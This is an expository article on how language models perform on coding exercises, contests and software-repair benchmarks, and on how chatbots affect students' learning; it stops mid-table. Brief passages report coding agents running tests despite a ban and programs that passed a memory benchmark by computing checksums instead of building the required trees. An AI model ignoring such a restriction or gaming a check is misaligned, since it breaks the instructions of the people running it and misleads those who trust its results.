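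*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) tested nine fairly small open models on 2,707 LeetCode problems in up to twelve programming languages. Every model did much worse on the problems LeetCode labels hard than on those it labels easy. The correlation between a model's success and the share of human submissions that LeetCode had accepted was only 0.13 to 0.36, which seems to suggest that difficulty matters less. But acceptance rates are a crude measure of difficulty, since the two Kattis problems with the same 11% rate have very different difficulty ratings. Also, 63% of the failures were compile errors, which may depend more on the programming language than on the problem.

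Models also contain information about which problems people find hard. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes a simple formula trained to predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human ratings for Codeforces problems, but only 0.58 with difficulty scores for school mathematics problems, which came from other models' results. This does not show that a model struggles with the same problems as people, since it might recognise a hard problem by its topic and still solve it.

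People and models have different limitations, which is the best reason to expect them to find different problems hard. A person finds a segment-tree problem hard partly because they must remember long code and type it correctly before the contest ends. A model can produce standard code quickly and usually without mistakes. It has no such advantage when a solution requires working through separate cases, because the cases are specific to the problem. A difficulty rating combines all the reasons people fail, including some that hardly affect a model.

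Models also differ in how often they fail on hard problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* selected 51 hard tasks using model failures and expert checks. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini only 30. The leading models now solve nearly all hard problems on LeetCode. In *PerfArena*, which tested models on LeetCode problems, number theory had the lowest acceptance rate, or tied for the lowest, for every model. Those rates ranged from 24% to 90%, but the test contained only three number theory problems. In LiveCodeBench Pro, number theory problems have an average difficulty rating of 1884, close to the overall average of 1827, so people do not find them unusually hard.

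## How retries, longer reasoning and running the code raised success rates

In the 2023 Kattis experiment, ChatGPT had one attempt at each problem, did not reason at length before answering, and could not run its program. Researchers have since lifted each of these restrictions and measured gains ranging from about one percentage point to more than 40. The size of the gain depends largely on whether there is a reliable way to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

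### Several attempts

A chat model picks each piece of text partly by chance, so a second request can succeed where the first failed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, estimated it by having the model write n programs for a problem and counting the c programs that passed the tests. The estimate is

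pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. Suppose 3 of 10 programs are right. A single program picked at random is right 30% of the time. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 21 of them contain only wrong programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

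A simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 83%, but it treats 30% as the model's exact success rate, and the result is too low on average. For example, a model that solves a problem half of the time has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two attempts. If researchers repeatedly estimate this chance, using two programs each time, the simpler calculation averages 62.5%, while the formula above averages 75%.

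On 164 short problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts and only one had to be right. Its chance of success varied enormously between problems. It was 90% for adding 1 to every number in a list, 17% for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% for undoing a rearrangement of letters. If it had been 28.8% on every problem, ten attempts would have been enough to solve 97% of them. Retrying helps most with problems that a model already solves occasionally. Five attempts raise the 17% chance to about 61%, but even a hundred raise the 0.5% chance only to about 39%.

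Pass@k also counts a problem as solved when nobody could have told which attempt was right without the tests. Chen and colleagues compare it to having an oracle that knows the tests. In their experiment with a version of Codex further trained on correct functions, a single program solved 37.7% of the problems. Using the tests to choose from 100 programs raised this to 77.5%, but choosing the program with the model's highest confidence score raised it only to 44.5%, about a sixth of the gain from using the tests. Students who can submit to Kattis as often as they like can use its tests in the same way, but students whose teacher marks their work only once cannot.

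*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more elaborate way to choose which programs to submit. OpenAI's system o1-ioi wrote thousands of programs for each problem of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, and could submit 50 of them. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. It then ranked the groups, partly by whether their programs passed the public tests. This method earned 213 of 600 points, whereas submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the score would have been 362, so the system had written many good programs that it did not select.

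### Rewording the problem and returning the errors

A person can also help the model by explaining the exercise further. In *Conversing with Copilot*, the study that Savelka and colleagues later cited, Denny, Kumar and Giacaman (2022) tested Copilot on 166 beginners' exercises. Copilot failed 87 of them when given the original text. For each of these, the researchers looked at the failed tests and added explanations in plain English, without changing the code. Copilot then solved 53 of the 87.

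One exercise asks for the average length of all strings in a list that contain a given string s. Copilot's program wrongly multiplied the length of s by the number of matches and divided by the size of the whole list. The researchers added three lines of instructions: count the strings that contain s, sum their lengths, and divide the total by the count. Copilot then wrote a correct program. Hints this close to code worked best, but someone who can write them has already solved most of the exercise. Longer hints often failed. Copilot never solved 34 of the exercises, and the researchers attributed 11 of those failures to the length of the text they had added.

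They did not resubmit the original texts for comparison, so some of the 53 successes may be due to extra attempts alone. The same may be true of the bioinformatics exercises that ChatGPT solved only on later attempts. Piccolo and colleagues list 151 responses to failed attempts, and 42 of them only repeated the original task or asked ChatGPT to try again. During longer conversations about six of the exercises, ChatGPT began writing code that no longer addressed the task, although it eventually solved all six.

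The Python project tasks give better evidence that feedback itself helps. Savelka and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' output, so a repeated request without feedback would have produced much the same program. The feedback came from the course's automatic grader. In one example, the grader reported that a book's page count was text instead of a whole number. The model corrected this and a similar mistake that the grader had not reported.

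Feedback raised GPT-3.5's score by about 13 percentage points and GPT-4's by about 12, but GPT-4 had fewer points left to gain. It recovered 41% of the points it had missed at first, compared with 28% for GPT-3.5.

Feedback stopped helping when it left out information the model needed. In a project on debugging, code style and testing, GPT-4 resubmitted its work 34 times and still earned only 42 of 95 points. The grader gave GPT-4 the percentage of a program its tests covered, but only students could see which lines the tests had missed. Other failures are harder to explain this way. A style checker flagged lines longer than 79 characters, but GPT-4 never managed to shorten one that had 81.

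### Training models to reason at length

A reasoning model writes out its working, often called a chain of thought, before it gives the answer. On the pair-counting problem from the first section, it might consider the double loop, reject it as too slow and try sorting the numbers. Ordinary chat models can also write such steps when prompted, but reasoning models are specially trained to do it well.

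The model is trained with reinforcement learning. It attempts many problems and receives a reward when its answer is right. The training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to rewards more likely. This method requires a way to check answers, but no written solutions for the model to imitate. Programming problems come with tests that check answers automatically. According to OpenAI, its o1 model learned this way to correct its own errors, break problems into parts and try another approach when one fails.

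OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024, which were held after the models' training data ended, using the full tests and time limits. The last column of the table is calculated from the ratings with the Elo formula.

| System | Codeforces rating | Share of contestants below it | Chance of solving a problem rated 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 808 | 11% | 0.1% |
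| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% | 1.4% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% | 13% |
| o1-ioi (further training on programming) | 1807 | 93% | 25% |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% | 63% |
| o1-ioi with the full selection method | 2214 | 98% | 77% |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8% | 98% |

Comparing GPT-4o with o1-preview gives the best measure of what reasoning adds by itself, because o1-preview, unlike o1, was not trained to run code. o1-preview scored 450 points higher than GPT-4o, which multiplies the odds of solving any given problem by about 13.

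Outside OpenAI, Hossain, Tabassum and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ProS*, gave five models one attempt at each of 166 problems from the ICPC World Finals. GPT-4o and two other models without reasoning training solved none. The reasoning models did better, with o1-mini solving 16 and o1-preview 15. The researchers gave these two extra instructions to work step by step, which makes the comparison slightly uneven but is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

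Longer reasoning also got rid of most compilation failures and crashes. Of GPT-4o's 166 programs, 80 failed to compile or crashed, compared with 10 of o1-mini's. But the number of programs that gave a wrong answer rose from 55 for GPT-4o to 124 for o1-mini, because the programs that now ran were still usually wrong, as one might expect on some of the hardest problems university students face.

Hossain and colleagues suspect that contamination raised the scores on older problems. Both reasoning models solved 25% of the 2017 problems. The researchers tested the 13 problems from 2024 within a day of the contest, and o1-mini solved two (15.4%) and o1-preview one (7.7%). This is weak evidence, because 2024 had few problems, 2017 was the models' best year, and o1-mini did better on the 2024 problems than it did over all years (9.6%).

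### Running the code and revising it

A coding agent typically works in a loop in which it reads the task and any existing code, writes or changes something, runs tests, reads the results and revises. Even a simple check that runs the code can help a lot. When o1-ioi rejected every program that failed the public tests, its rating rose by 285 points. The same check would have caught the 89 programs in the Kattis experiment that failed the first test.

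Samples are often too small to reveal subtler mistakes, so for some problems OpenAI's o3 also writes a second program that is slow but simple, runs both programs on small random inputs and compares the outputs. For pair counting, the double loop could serve as the slow program and the two-pointer method as the fast one. If the outputs differ, at least one of the programs contains a mistake. o3 learned this procedure without anyone designing it. With 50 submissions per problem, a later version of the model scored 396 points on the 2024 olympiad problems, compared with 213 for o1-ioi and its hand-built selection method, although o3 also had much more training.

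Some of the benefit comes from thinking about tests, even if the computer never runs them. In *SolidCoder* (2026), GPT-4o solved 42.4% of a collection of contest problems by writing programs directly, and 77.0% with a longer procedure that included planning, tests and execution. The score was 69.1% when the model traced its program in text instead of running it, so real execution added about 8 points. Leaving out the planning stage lowered the score by nearly 24 points. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) likewise found gains of 2 to 8 points when models predicted what their programs would print and used the predictions to choose among the programs, though actual execution still worked better.

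Tests that a model writes for itself can be wrong because the model may misjudge the expected result. *CP-Agent* (2026), which describes a system that uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to solve contest problems, examined 117 programs that had passed the public tests and found that 51 were wrong. The system's additional tests caught 40 of the 51 but also rejected 19 of the 66 correct programs. Even so, with verification and extra tests, the model's success rate on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 25.8% to 46.1%. The cost per problem rose from 0.2 cents to 4.3 cents.

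A controlled test on a different kind of task found almost no benefit from running the code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents try to fix 200 reported bugs in real Python projects, with and without permission to run code. Two of the agents were commercial products, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. (OpenAI has reused the name Codex for its coding agent.) On average, these two fixed 69.75% of the bugs when they could run code freely and 68.5% when they could not. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half the time when it could not run code.

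The agents did not always obey the ban. Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per bug, so the researchers repeated half of its trials with the commands blocked. It then fixed 63 of 100 bugs, compared with 67 with free access. Judging by how many bugs an agent fixed under only one of the two conditions, the true benefit for the commercial agents could be up to about four points. The experiment therefore rules out a large average gain on these bugs but not a modest one.

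Running the code helped little here, probably because the agents' own tests were unreliable. For between 81% and 100% of the bugs that the commercial agents failed to fix, the attempted fix had passed the agent's own checks. An agent that misunderstands a bug report is likely to write a test with the same misunderstanding, so a wrong fix can pass it. Contest problems, by contrast, come with sample outputs that are known to be right, and a slow but correct program can often generate more. The newer models may also have had less need to run code, since more than half of their attempts involved a single edit.

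Too much test output can reduce the number of bugs an agent fixes. OpenCode, a freely available agent running a much smaller model, fixed 31 of the 200 bugs when the researchers asked it to run tests only about once, but only 20 when it could run them without a limit. Long test reports filled the limited amount of text the model could take in, and the agent more often ended without a fix.

For beginners' exercises, running the code is most clearly useful for catching errors that the computer reports automatically, such as the compile errors in the two Tartu programs that scored zero.

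### Looking up similar problems

Contest problems often reuse the same methods, so a solved problem might help a model with a new one. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* tested this with six models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025. A search program compared each test problem by meaning with more than 13,000 solved problems and added up to three close matches, with their solutions, to the prompt. It found a match for 81 of the 165 test problems, and the researchers used only those 81.

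| Added to the prompt | Average over six models | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9% | 61.7% |
| Random solved problems | 17.3% | 59.3% |
| Similar solved problems | 20.4% | 64.2% |

The improvement amounts to 12 more correct programs out of 486, and two more for DeepSeek-R1, though the researchers call it substantial. Each model had one attempt per problem in each condition, so chance could account for much of the improvement. The choice of model mattered far more. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 50 of the 81 problems without any help, and none of the others solved more than 15.

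Problems with similar text can need different algorithms. With the added examples, DeepSeek-R1's estimated rating rose from 1604 to 2191 on number theory, where solving a problem can depend on a single formula, but fell from 2063 to 1851 on data structures. Each rating is based on a small group of problems, so one or two results can change it substantially.

*CP-Agent* instead looked up earlier repairs of faulty programs. This raised its success rate from 46.1% to 48.5% and lowered the cost from 4.3 to 3.5 cents per problem, presumably because the system wasted fewer attempts. Looking up similar problems also raised success rates by only two or three points.

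### What a student gets in an ordinary chat window

By late 2026, free chatbots offered most of these methods in some form, but students often had to ask for them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for free accounts. It answered quickly by default. For longer reasoning, users selected an option called Think, which was available in the mobile app and still rolling out on the web. The stronger GPT-6 Sol required a paid plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Plus included its medium and high thinking levels, and the highest level required Pro, Business or Enterprise.

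A chatbot given an exercise may not run the program it writes. OpenAI says that ChatGPT writes and runs Python for some data-analysis tasks, and free accounts have a separate limit on data analysis. Anthropic turns code execution on by default for all Claude users, including those on the free plan. It tells software developers that the model decides when running code is worthwhile, and advises them to ask explicitly in borderline cases. A student can likewise ask the chatbot to run the program on the sample input and show the actual output.

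Coding agents such as Codex work directly with a student's files and repeatedly test and revise code without a request for each step. They no longer always require payment. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) and Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) both describe limited access to Codex on free accounts. The Plus plan adds GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, to Codex.

Retries cost nothing on a free ChatGPT account, which allows unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse. Free users can also have ChatGPT search the web, which may turn up a similar problem or a finished solution to the same one. But neither a chatbot nor an agent normally has the judge's hidden tests. After a rejection on Kattis, the student has to report the verdict to ChatGPT, and "wrong answer" gives it little information about the error. An error message from running the program, or a small input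 for which the student has worked out the correct output by hand, gives the model much more information.

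## Which programming tasks the models of late 2026 solve and which they do not

In late 2026, the leading models solve nearly every exercise on a practice site with one attempt at each, and systems built for contests have outscored the best human contestants. Results are much weaker when code has to do more than pass tests, for example when a change to an existing program has to satisfy the people who maintain it.

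### Published exercises

The LeetCode test in *PerfArena* covered 13 models and ended on November 4, 2026. Each model attempted 99 problems once in each of seven languages, for a total of 693 attempts per model, and LeetCode judged the programs.

A similar test from 2023 used GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. *Programming with ChatGPT* (Bucaioni, Ekedahl and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 240 LeetCode problems, half for C++ and half for Java, with up to three attempts at each. The paper breaks down success rates by difficulty only for C++ and describes the Java results as similar. The table gives the share of first answers that passed. Its last column covers ten longer programs from another collection.

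| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 99% | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% | 94% | 87% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99% | 94% | 73% | 34% |
| GPT-4 in 2023, C++ only (Bucaioni and colleagues) | 97% | 97% | 77% | not tested |

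LeetCode rejected only two of GPT-6 Astra's 693 programs. It rejected about one in eight of the programs that GPT-5.6 Luna, the default model for free ChatGPT accounts, wrote for hard problems. Few failures show that a problem was beyond the model, because the model usually solved the same problem in another language. Luna failed one problem in all seven languages, and GPT-5.4 mini failed five. The other eleven models each solved every problem in at least one language.

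GPT-4's scores from 2023 are less precise than they look. The reported 96.67% and 76.67% are consistent with 30 problems per level, with GPT-4 solving 23 of the hard ones and 29 at each of the other two levels, although the study describes 120 problems for C++. With only 30 problems, GPT-4's true success rate on hard ones could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. When the researchers sent back the failed test or the error message, GPT-4 solved five of the seven hard problems it had missed, but it solved no more on a third attempt.

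According to the table, GPT-4 was already about as good in 2023 as GPT-5.4 mini is now, and the best models had little left to gain. But the use of old public problems probably inflated GPT-4's score. In OpenAI's test, mentioned earlier, GPT-4 did much worse on LeetCode, especially on medium problems. Bucaioni and colleagues picked problems at random within each topic and level, so many of them had probably been online for years, along with their solutions. They note that training on LeetCode data would help ChatGPT pass LeetCode's tests.

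The newer models have the same advantage. According to *PerfArena*, its problems and many of their fastest solutions are almost certainly in the models' training data. Its scores are therefore a good guide to how the models do on exercises a teacher takes from LeetCode, but a poorer guide to how they would do on new problems of the same difficulty.

The scores do not describe LeetCode as a whole, because the researchers chose problems for comparing how fast the models' programs run. From 1,973 candidates, they kept the 33 at each level with the largest ratio between slow and fast accepted programs. This removed many trivial tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, which could have lowered the scores. It also favored problems where LeetCode accepts slow methods. A problem like pair counting, with a time limit that rules out the double loop, was less likely to be selected, which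 could have raised the scores.

The longer programs come from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a public collection for comparing the speed of programming languages. One simulates the motion of planets, another generates DNA sequences and a third draws a fractal. These tasks, like those on Kattis, require a whole program, while LeetCode and CodingBat tasks require only a function. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 97% of its LeetCode attempts but only 22 of 70 (31%) on these tasks. Models were also much more likely than on LeetCode to succeed in some languages and fail in others.

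### New contest problems

Contest finals avoid the problem of published solutions, since contestants see the problems only when the contest begins.

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, each team of three students had one computer and five hours to solve 12 problems. The best student team solved 11, and OpenAI's system solved all 12. The technology news site The Decoder reports in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* that GPT-5 wrote the accepted programs for 11 problems and an experimental model chose which programs to submit. The experimental model solved the last problem itself, on the ninth submission. Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, including one that no human team solved.

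ICPC now lists its next finals for April 4 to 9, 2027, although University of Waterloo's *Waterloo takes second place at 2026 ICPC North America Championship* gives the dates as November 15 to 20, 2026.

OpenAI's system won more clearly in an exhibition match against the human finalists at the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. No human solved problems C or E. The system had still not solved D or E after two hours and several attempts. It solved D after about three hours and E later.

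A leading contestant known as Psyho describes AtCoder's problems as heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that models did worst on problems that depend on an insight, so the AtCoder result suggests that this weakness has shrunk a lot, at least for a system with hours to work. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

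In August 2026, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia also outscored every human contestant on the problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, which sets six problems worth 100 points each. The system scored 535.4, while the best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that they ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, under the contestants' time limit, without internet access, and with at most 50 submissions per problem. The olympiad did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings.

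Nvidia's system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, the model wrote about 200 programs for a problem, and the system submitted ten different ones. The olympiad's judge returned a score for each part of the problem, and the model used these scores and some of the earlier programs in the next round. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs. The system ran them on inputs the model had generated, ranked the results and submitted the top ten. In total, the model wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem, and the run used as many as 760 GPUs.

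Luck affected the margin somewhat but probably had little effect on who won. In five later runs with only 200 programs in the last round, the system averaged 521.7 points, and its lowest score was 495, just below Xu's.

### What a single answer achieves

The contest scores are a poor guide to the quality of the single program a student gets by pasting a problem into a chatbot. Ficek and colleagues tested an earlier version of their larger model on the 2025 olympiad problems. With one program per problem, it averaged 304 of 600 points, well below the 438 needed for a gold medal. With 50 submissions and the judge's feedback, it averaged 502.

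For the live contest, the researchers compressed their model so that it ran 3.7 times as fast. This lowered its single-answer score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, which they accepted because the faster model could write many more programs in the time available.

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary use. Alarifi and Alam gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three olympiad tasks, in nine different wordings, and collected 81 separate answers to each task. The model reasoned at medium effort and could not revise its answers.

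| Task | GPT-5.5, average of 100 | Contestants, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner Challenge (2022) | 67 | 37 to 38 |
| Message (2024) | 31 | 37 to 38 |
| Migrations (2025) | 25 | 37 to 38 |

In the Message task, the solver must find a way to send data in packets of 31 bits when an adversary controls 15 of the bits in each packet. The sender knows which 15, but the receiver doesn't. Methods that use fewer packets earn more points. GPT-5.5's typical score of about 31 suggests that it usually found a method that worked but used too many packets.

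The contestants had up to 50 submissions per task and five hours for three tasks, so the comparison is uneven. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage, because all three tasks and their solutions were public before its training data ended. Its scores fell from the oldest task to the newest, which might reflect how long the solutions had been online, but three tasks are too few to tell. The prompt's wording made a clear difference only on Prisoner Challenge, where a prompt about competing against other solvers averaged 79 points and one written as if for a student averaged 58.

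A model can solve many more problems with a single answer if it reasons for long enough. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a freely available model, solved an average of 69.6% of the 2025 ICPC finals problems at its highest reasoning setting, with one program per problem. That is a little over eight of the 12 problems, and the lowest-ranked gold medal team solved nine. But models write a lot of text at this setting. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote about 120,000 tokens per answer on the 2025 olympiad problems, roughly the length of a novel, whereas GPT-6 Astra averaged 321 tokens per correct LeetCode solution.

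Other general models are still weak on such problems. In a ranking by Vals AI, a company that tests models, the bottom five of 46 models scored between 2% and 23% on olympiad problems.

### Problems with no known best answer

Every contest problem described so far has a solution that its authors know. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) contains 156 problems for which nobody knows the best answer but a computer can check and score any answer. Of these, 107 are adapted from contests and classical problems, and 49 are problems from computer science research, such as choosing the best paths for moving data between cloud providers.

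In one problem, the program must pack a set of shapes made of square cells into as small a rectangle as possible. The score is the share of the rectangle that the shapes cover. A human expert's program scored 87%, and GPT-5's scored 47%. Both packings are valid, so a test that only checked for overlaps would have accepted both.

Mang and colleagues found that the best models of late 2025 were far behind human experts, and that more reasoning did not close the gap. The models often stopped once they had a working program and did not search for a much better method.

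However, the way the researchers chose the problems exaggerates this gap. For each contest-based problem, reviewers checked that the human solution was much stronger than the best model's. This excluded problems on which models matched the experts, so the results show that such gaps existed but not how common they were.

An OpenAI model did better in AtCoder's 2025 finals for optimisation problems of this kind. It worked for ten hours without help, led for part of the contest and finished second, behind Psyho. Models have also improved a great deal since *FrontierCS* appeared, so its results are a poor measure of how far behind people they are now.

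### A new algorithm

Models can now solve some research problems too. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of connections that links every point in a network. If the three possible roads between three villages cost 1, 2 and 3, building the first two is cheapest. Algorithms courses teach a simple method, which is to sort the connections by cost and then take each one that links two parts not yet connected.

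Sorting makes this method slower than linear time, so its running time grows faster than the number of connections. Researchers already had a method that takes linear time on average but relies on random choices. For decades, they had not known whether a method without random choices could do as well.

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with such a method. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the result that month in a blog post titled *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, and says that using AI this way has become standard in the field.

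This success shows that a model can find an unpublished method and that AI can solve a problem experts have failed to solve for decades. However, we can't estimate from one success how often the model fails at such problems. The question was also unusually precise, because a proposed algorithm either takes linear time on every network or does not, and experts can check the proof.

### Changes to existing software

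Professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing programs. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark for this work, consists of 500 tasks from real Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model has not seen.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require an error message whose exact wording isn't in the bug report. A model that has seen the original fix might reproduce that wording, while one that works out its own fix would fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore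 reflect better memory of the project instead of greater skill.

Newer tests have not all remained difficult, as the leading systems' scores of about 99% on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* show.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, uses a stricter standard. It grades a model's change to a project on whether the project's maintainer would accept it into the main version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models compared.

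The rejected changes were not necessarily broken. A maintainer may turn down a working change because it repeats existing code, alters parts unrelated to the request, or will be hard for others to understand. We cannot tell from the score alone how a skilled programmer new to the project would have done. The tasks also differ from those in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, so the stricter standard may account for only part of the difference between 99% and 49%.

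### What makes a task hard now

A task's difficulty for people no longer reliably predicts whether the best models can do it. GPT-6.2 Astra found an algorithm that researchers had failed to find for decades, but maintainers would probably reject many model-written changes that an experienced colleague could make in an afternoon. A better predictor is how completely the task specifies what a good answer is.

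Suppose a hiking club wants a program that divides the cost of a trip fairly among its members. On an online judge, the problem statement would define "fairly", specify what happens to a leftover cent, and include an example. The club's request leaves all of this out. Someone who went home early might pay less or the same, and a person who drove might get money back. A good programmer would ask what the club wants, but a model can choose the wrong interpretation and implement it flawlessly, and nobody will notice until the members see their bills. The coding agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment had a related problem, since most of their failed bug fixes had passed the agents' own tests.

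If the program has to become part of the club's existing accounting software, the model has to find many of the missing requirements in the code. One file may store amounts in cents and another in euros. An old rule about student discounts may exist only as a condition in a function with an unhelpful name. The results on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* suggest that a large codebase alone is not a serious obstacle for the leading systems. It becomes one when it contains rules that the request doesn't mention and the tests don't cover.

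Even a complete set of tests may miss qualities that matter to the people who use or maintain the program. The lecturers at Delft, for example, took off marks for duplicated code and incomplete documentation. *PerfArena* measured speed. On LeetCode, the slowest model's correct programs took 1.6 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's. On the longer programs, the largest difference was a factor of 3.6.

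*PerfArena* also reports a more extreme example from one of its longer tasks, which measures how efficiently a language handles memory. Programs must build a large number of trees (branching data structures) in memory and print a checksum for them. Four programs, three by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and one by GPT-5.5, calculated the checksums with a formula and never built a tree. Their output was correct, and they ran at least 22 times as fast as any program that built the trees. The automatic check accepted all four, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they investigated why the programs were so fast.

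## What students learn when a chatbot helps with the exercises

Teachers set exercises such as adding up the positive numbers in a list so that students learn to write other programs themselves. A chatbot can now correctly solve almost any such exercise, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the student could have written it. Researchers therefore need to measure assisted performance (how well someone does a task with AI) separately from learning (what the same person can do afterwards without it). They measure learning with an unaided test, which students take without AI.

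### How a chatbot could hurt or help learning

Research on learning has found that people often remember material better if they had to produce and recall it themselves, even when this makes them do worse during practice. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) applies this finding to programming. In the exercise above, a student who forgets the condition gets 9 instead of 11 for the list 4, −2, 7. To find and fix the mistake, the student has to follow the loop number by number, notice that it added the −2, and recall how to write a condition. A student who pastes the exercise into a chatbot does none of this and gets a program that prints 11.

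But a chatbot can also explain things on demand. The line `total = total + x` confuses some beginners because it looks like a false equation. A chatbot can explain within seconds that the line replaces the old total with a new one, and then answer follow-up questions. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, point out that personal tutoring improves learning and that chatbots could offer something like it to every student at any hour. They also warn that a beginner may not recognise a false explanation, and that someone who only reads explanations may put in less mental effort.

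Lehmann and colleagues divide learning into the number of topics a student covers and how well the student understands each one. A chatbot could raise one and lower the other. Suppose one student covers five topics and masters 80% of each, while another uses a chatbot to cover eight and masters 50% of each. Both have learned the same amount in total, but the first would do much better on an exam about the first five topics.

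### The average of ten studies

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies covering 1,069 programming students. Each study compared the exam results of students who had learned with AI and students who had learned without it. Because the exams used different scales, the researchers converted the results into effect sizes.

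An effect size expresses the difference between two groups' averages in units of the standard deviation. Maier and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is

g = (A − B)/s × (1 − 3/(4N − 9)),

where A and B are the averages of the groups with and without AI, s is the standard deviation within the groups and N is the total number of students. The last factor corrects a slight overestimate in small samples. For 56 students it lowers the result by 1.4%.

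The table converts the results of the meta-analysis to marks on an exam with a standard deviation of 15, where an effect size of 1 is a difference of 15 marks. It lists eleven results because one study contributed two.

| Results included | Effect size g | Difference in marks | 95% confidence interval in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.14 | 2.1 higher with AI | 2.7 lower to 7.1 higher |
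| Eight from unaided tests | −0.06 | 0.9 lower with AI | 5.4 lower to 3.6 higher |
| Three from tests that allowed AI | 0.76 | 11.4 higher with AI | 3.6 higher to 19.2 higher |

The overall figure of 0.14 combines results from tests that allowed AI and tests that didn't. When students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, their marks partly reflected what the AI could do. Only the unaided tests measure learning as defined here, and on those the students who had used AI did about as well as the others. The comparison between the two kinds of test is rough, because they come from different studies and Maier and colleagues rated all three studies that allowed AI in the exam as having a high or critical risk of bias.

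AI may have affected some students' learning even though the average effect was close to zero. The interval for unaided tests includes a loss of five marks, which could lower a student's grade. The results also varied by more than chance would explain. Across all eleven results, Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5, or 7.5 marks on the same exam. Whether the exam allowed AI explains a little under half of the variance in true effects, so even among similar tests, AI may well have helped in some courses and harmed in others. Study length, programming language and students' level of education explained none of it, but eleven results are too few to rule these factors out.

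### Better programs, weaker recall

Bergh and colleagues at the University of New South Wales measured performance and recall in the same students. They gave computer science students, mostly with less than a year of experience in C, 30 minutes to fill in a missing function in three short programs. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, and the other could search the web with Google's AI features switched off. Afterwards, all students answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later. The analysis covers 55 students, 29 of them with ChatGPT.

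| | With ChatGPT | With web search only |
|---|---|---|
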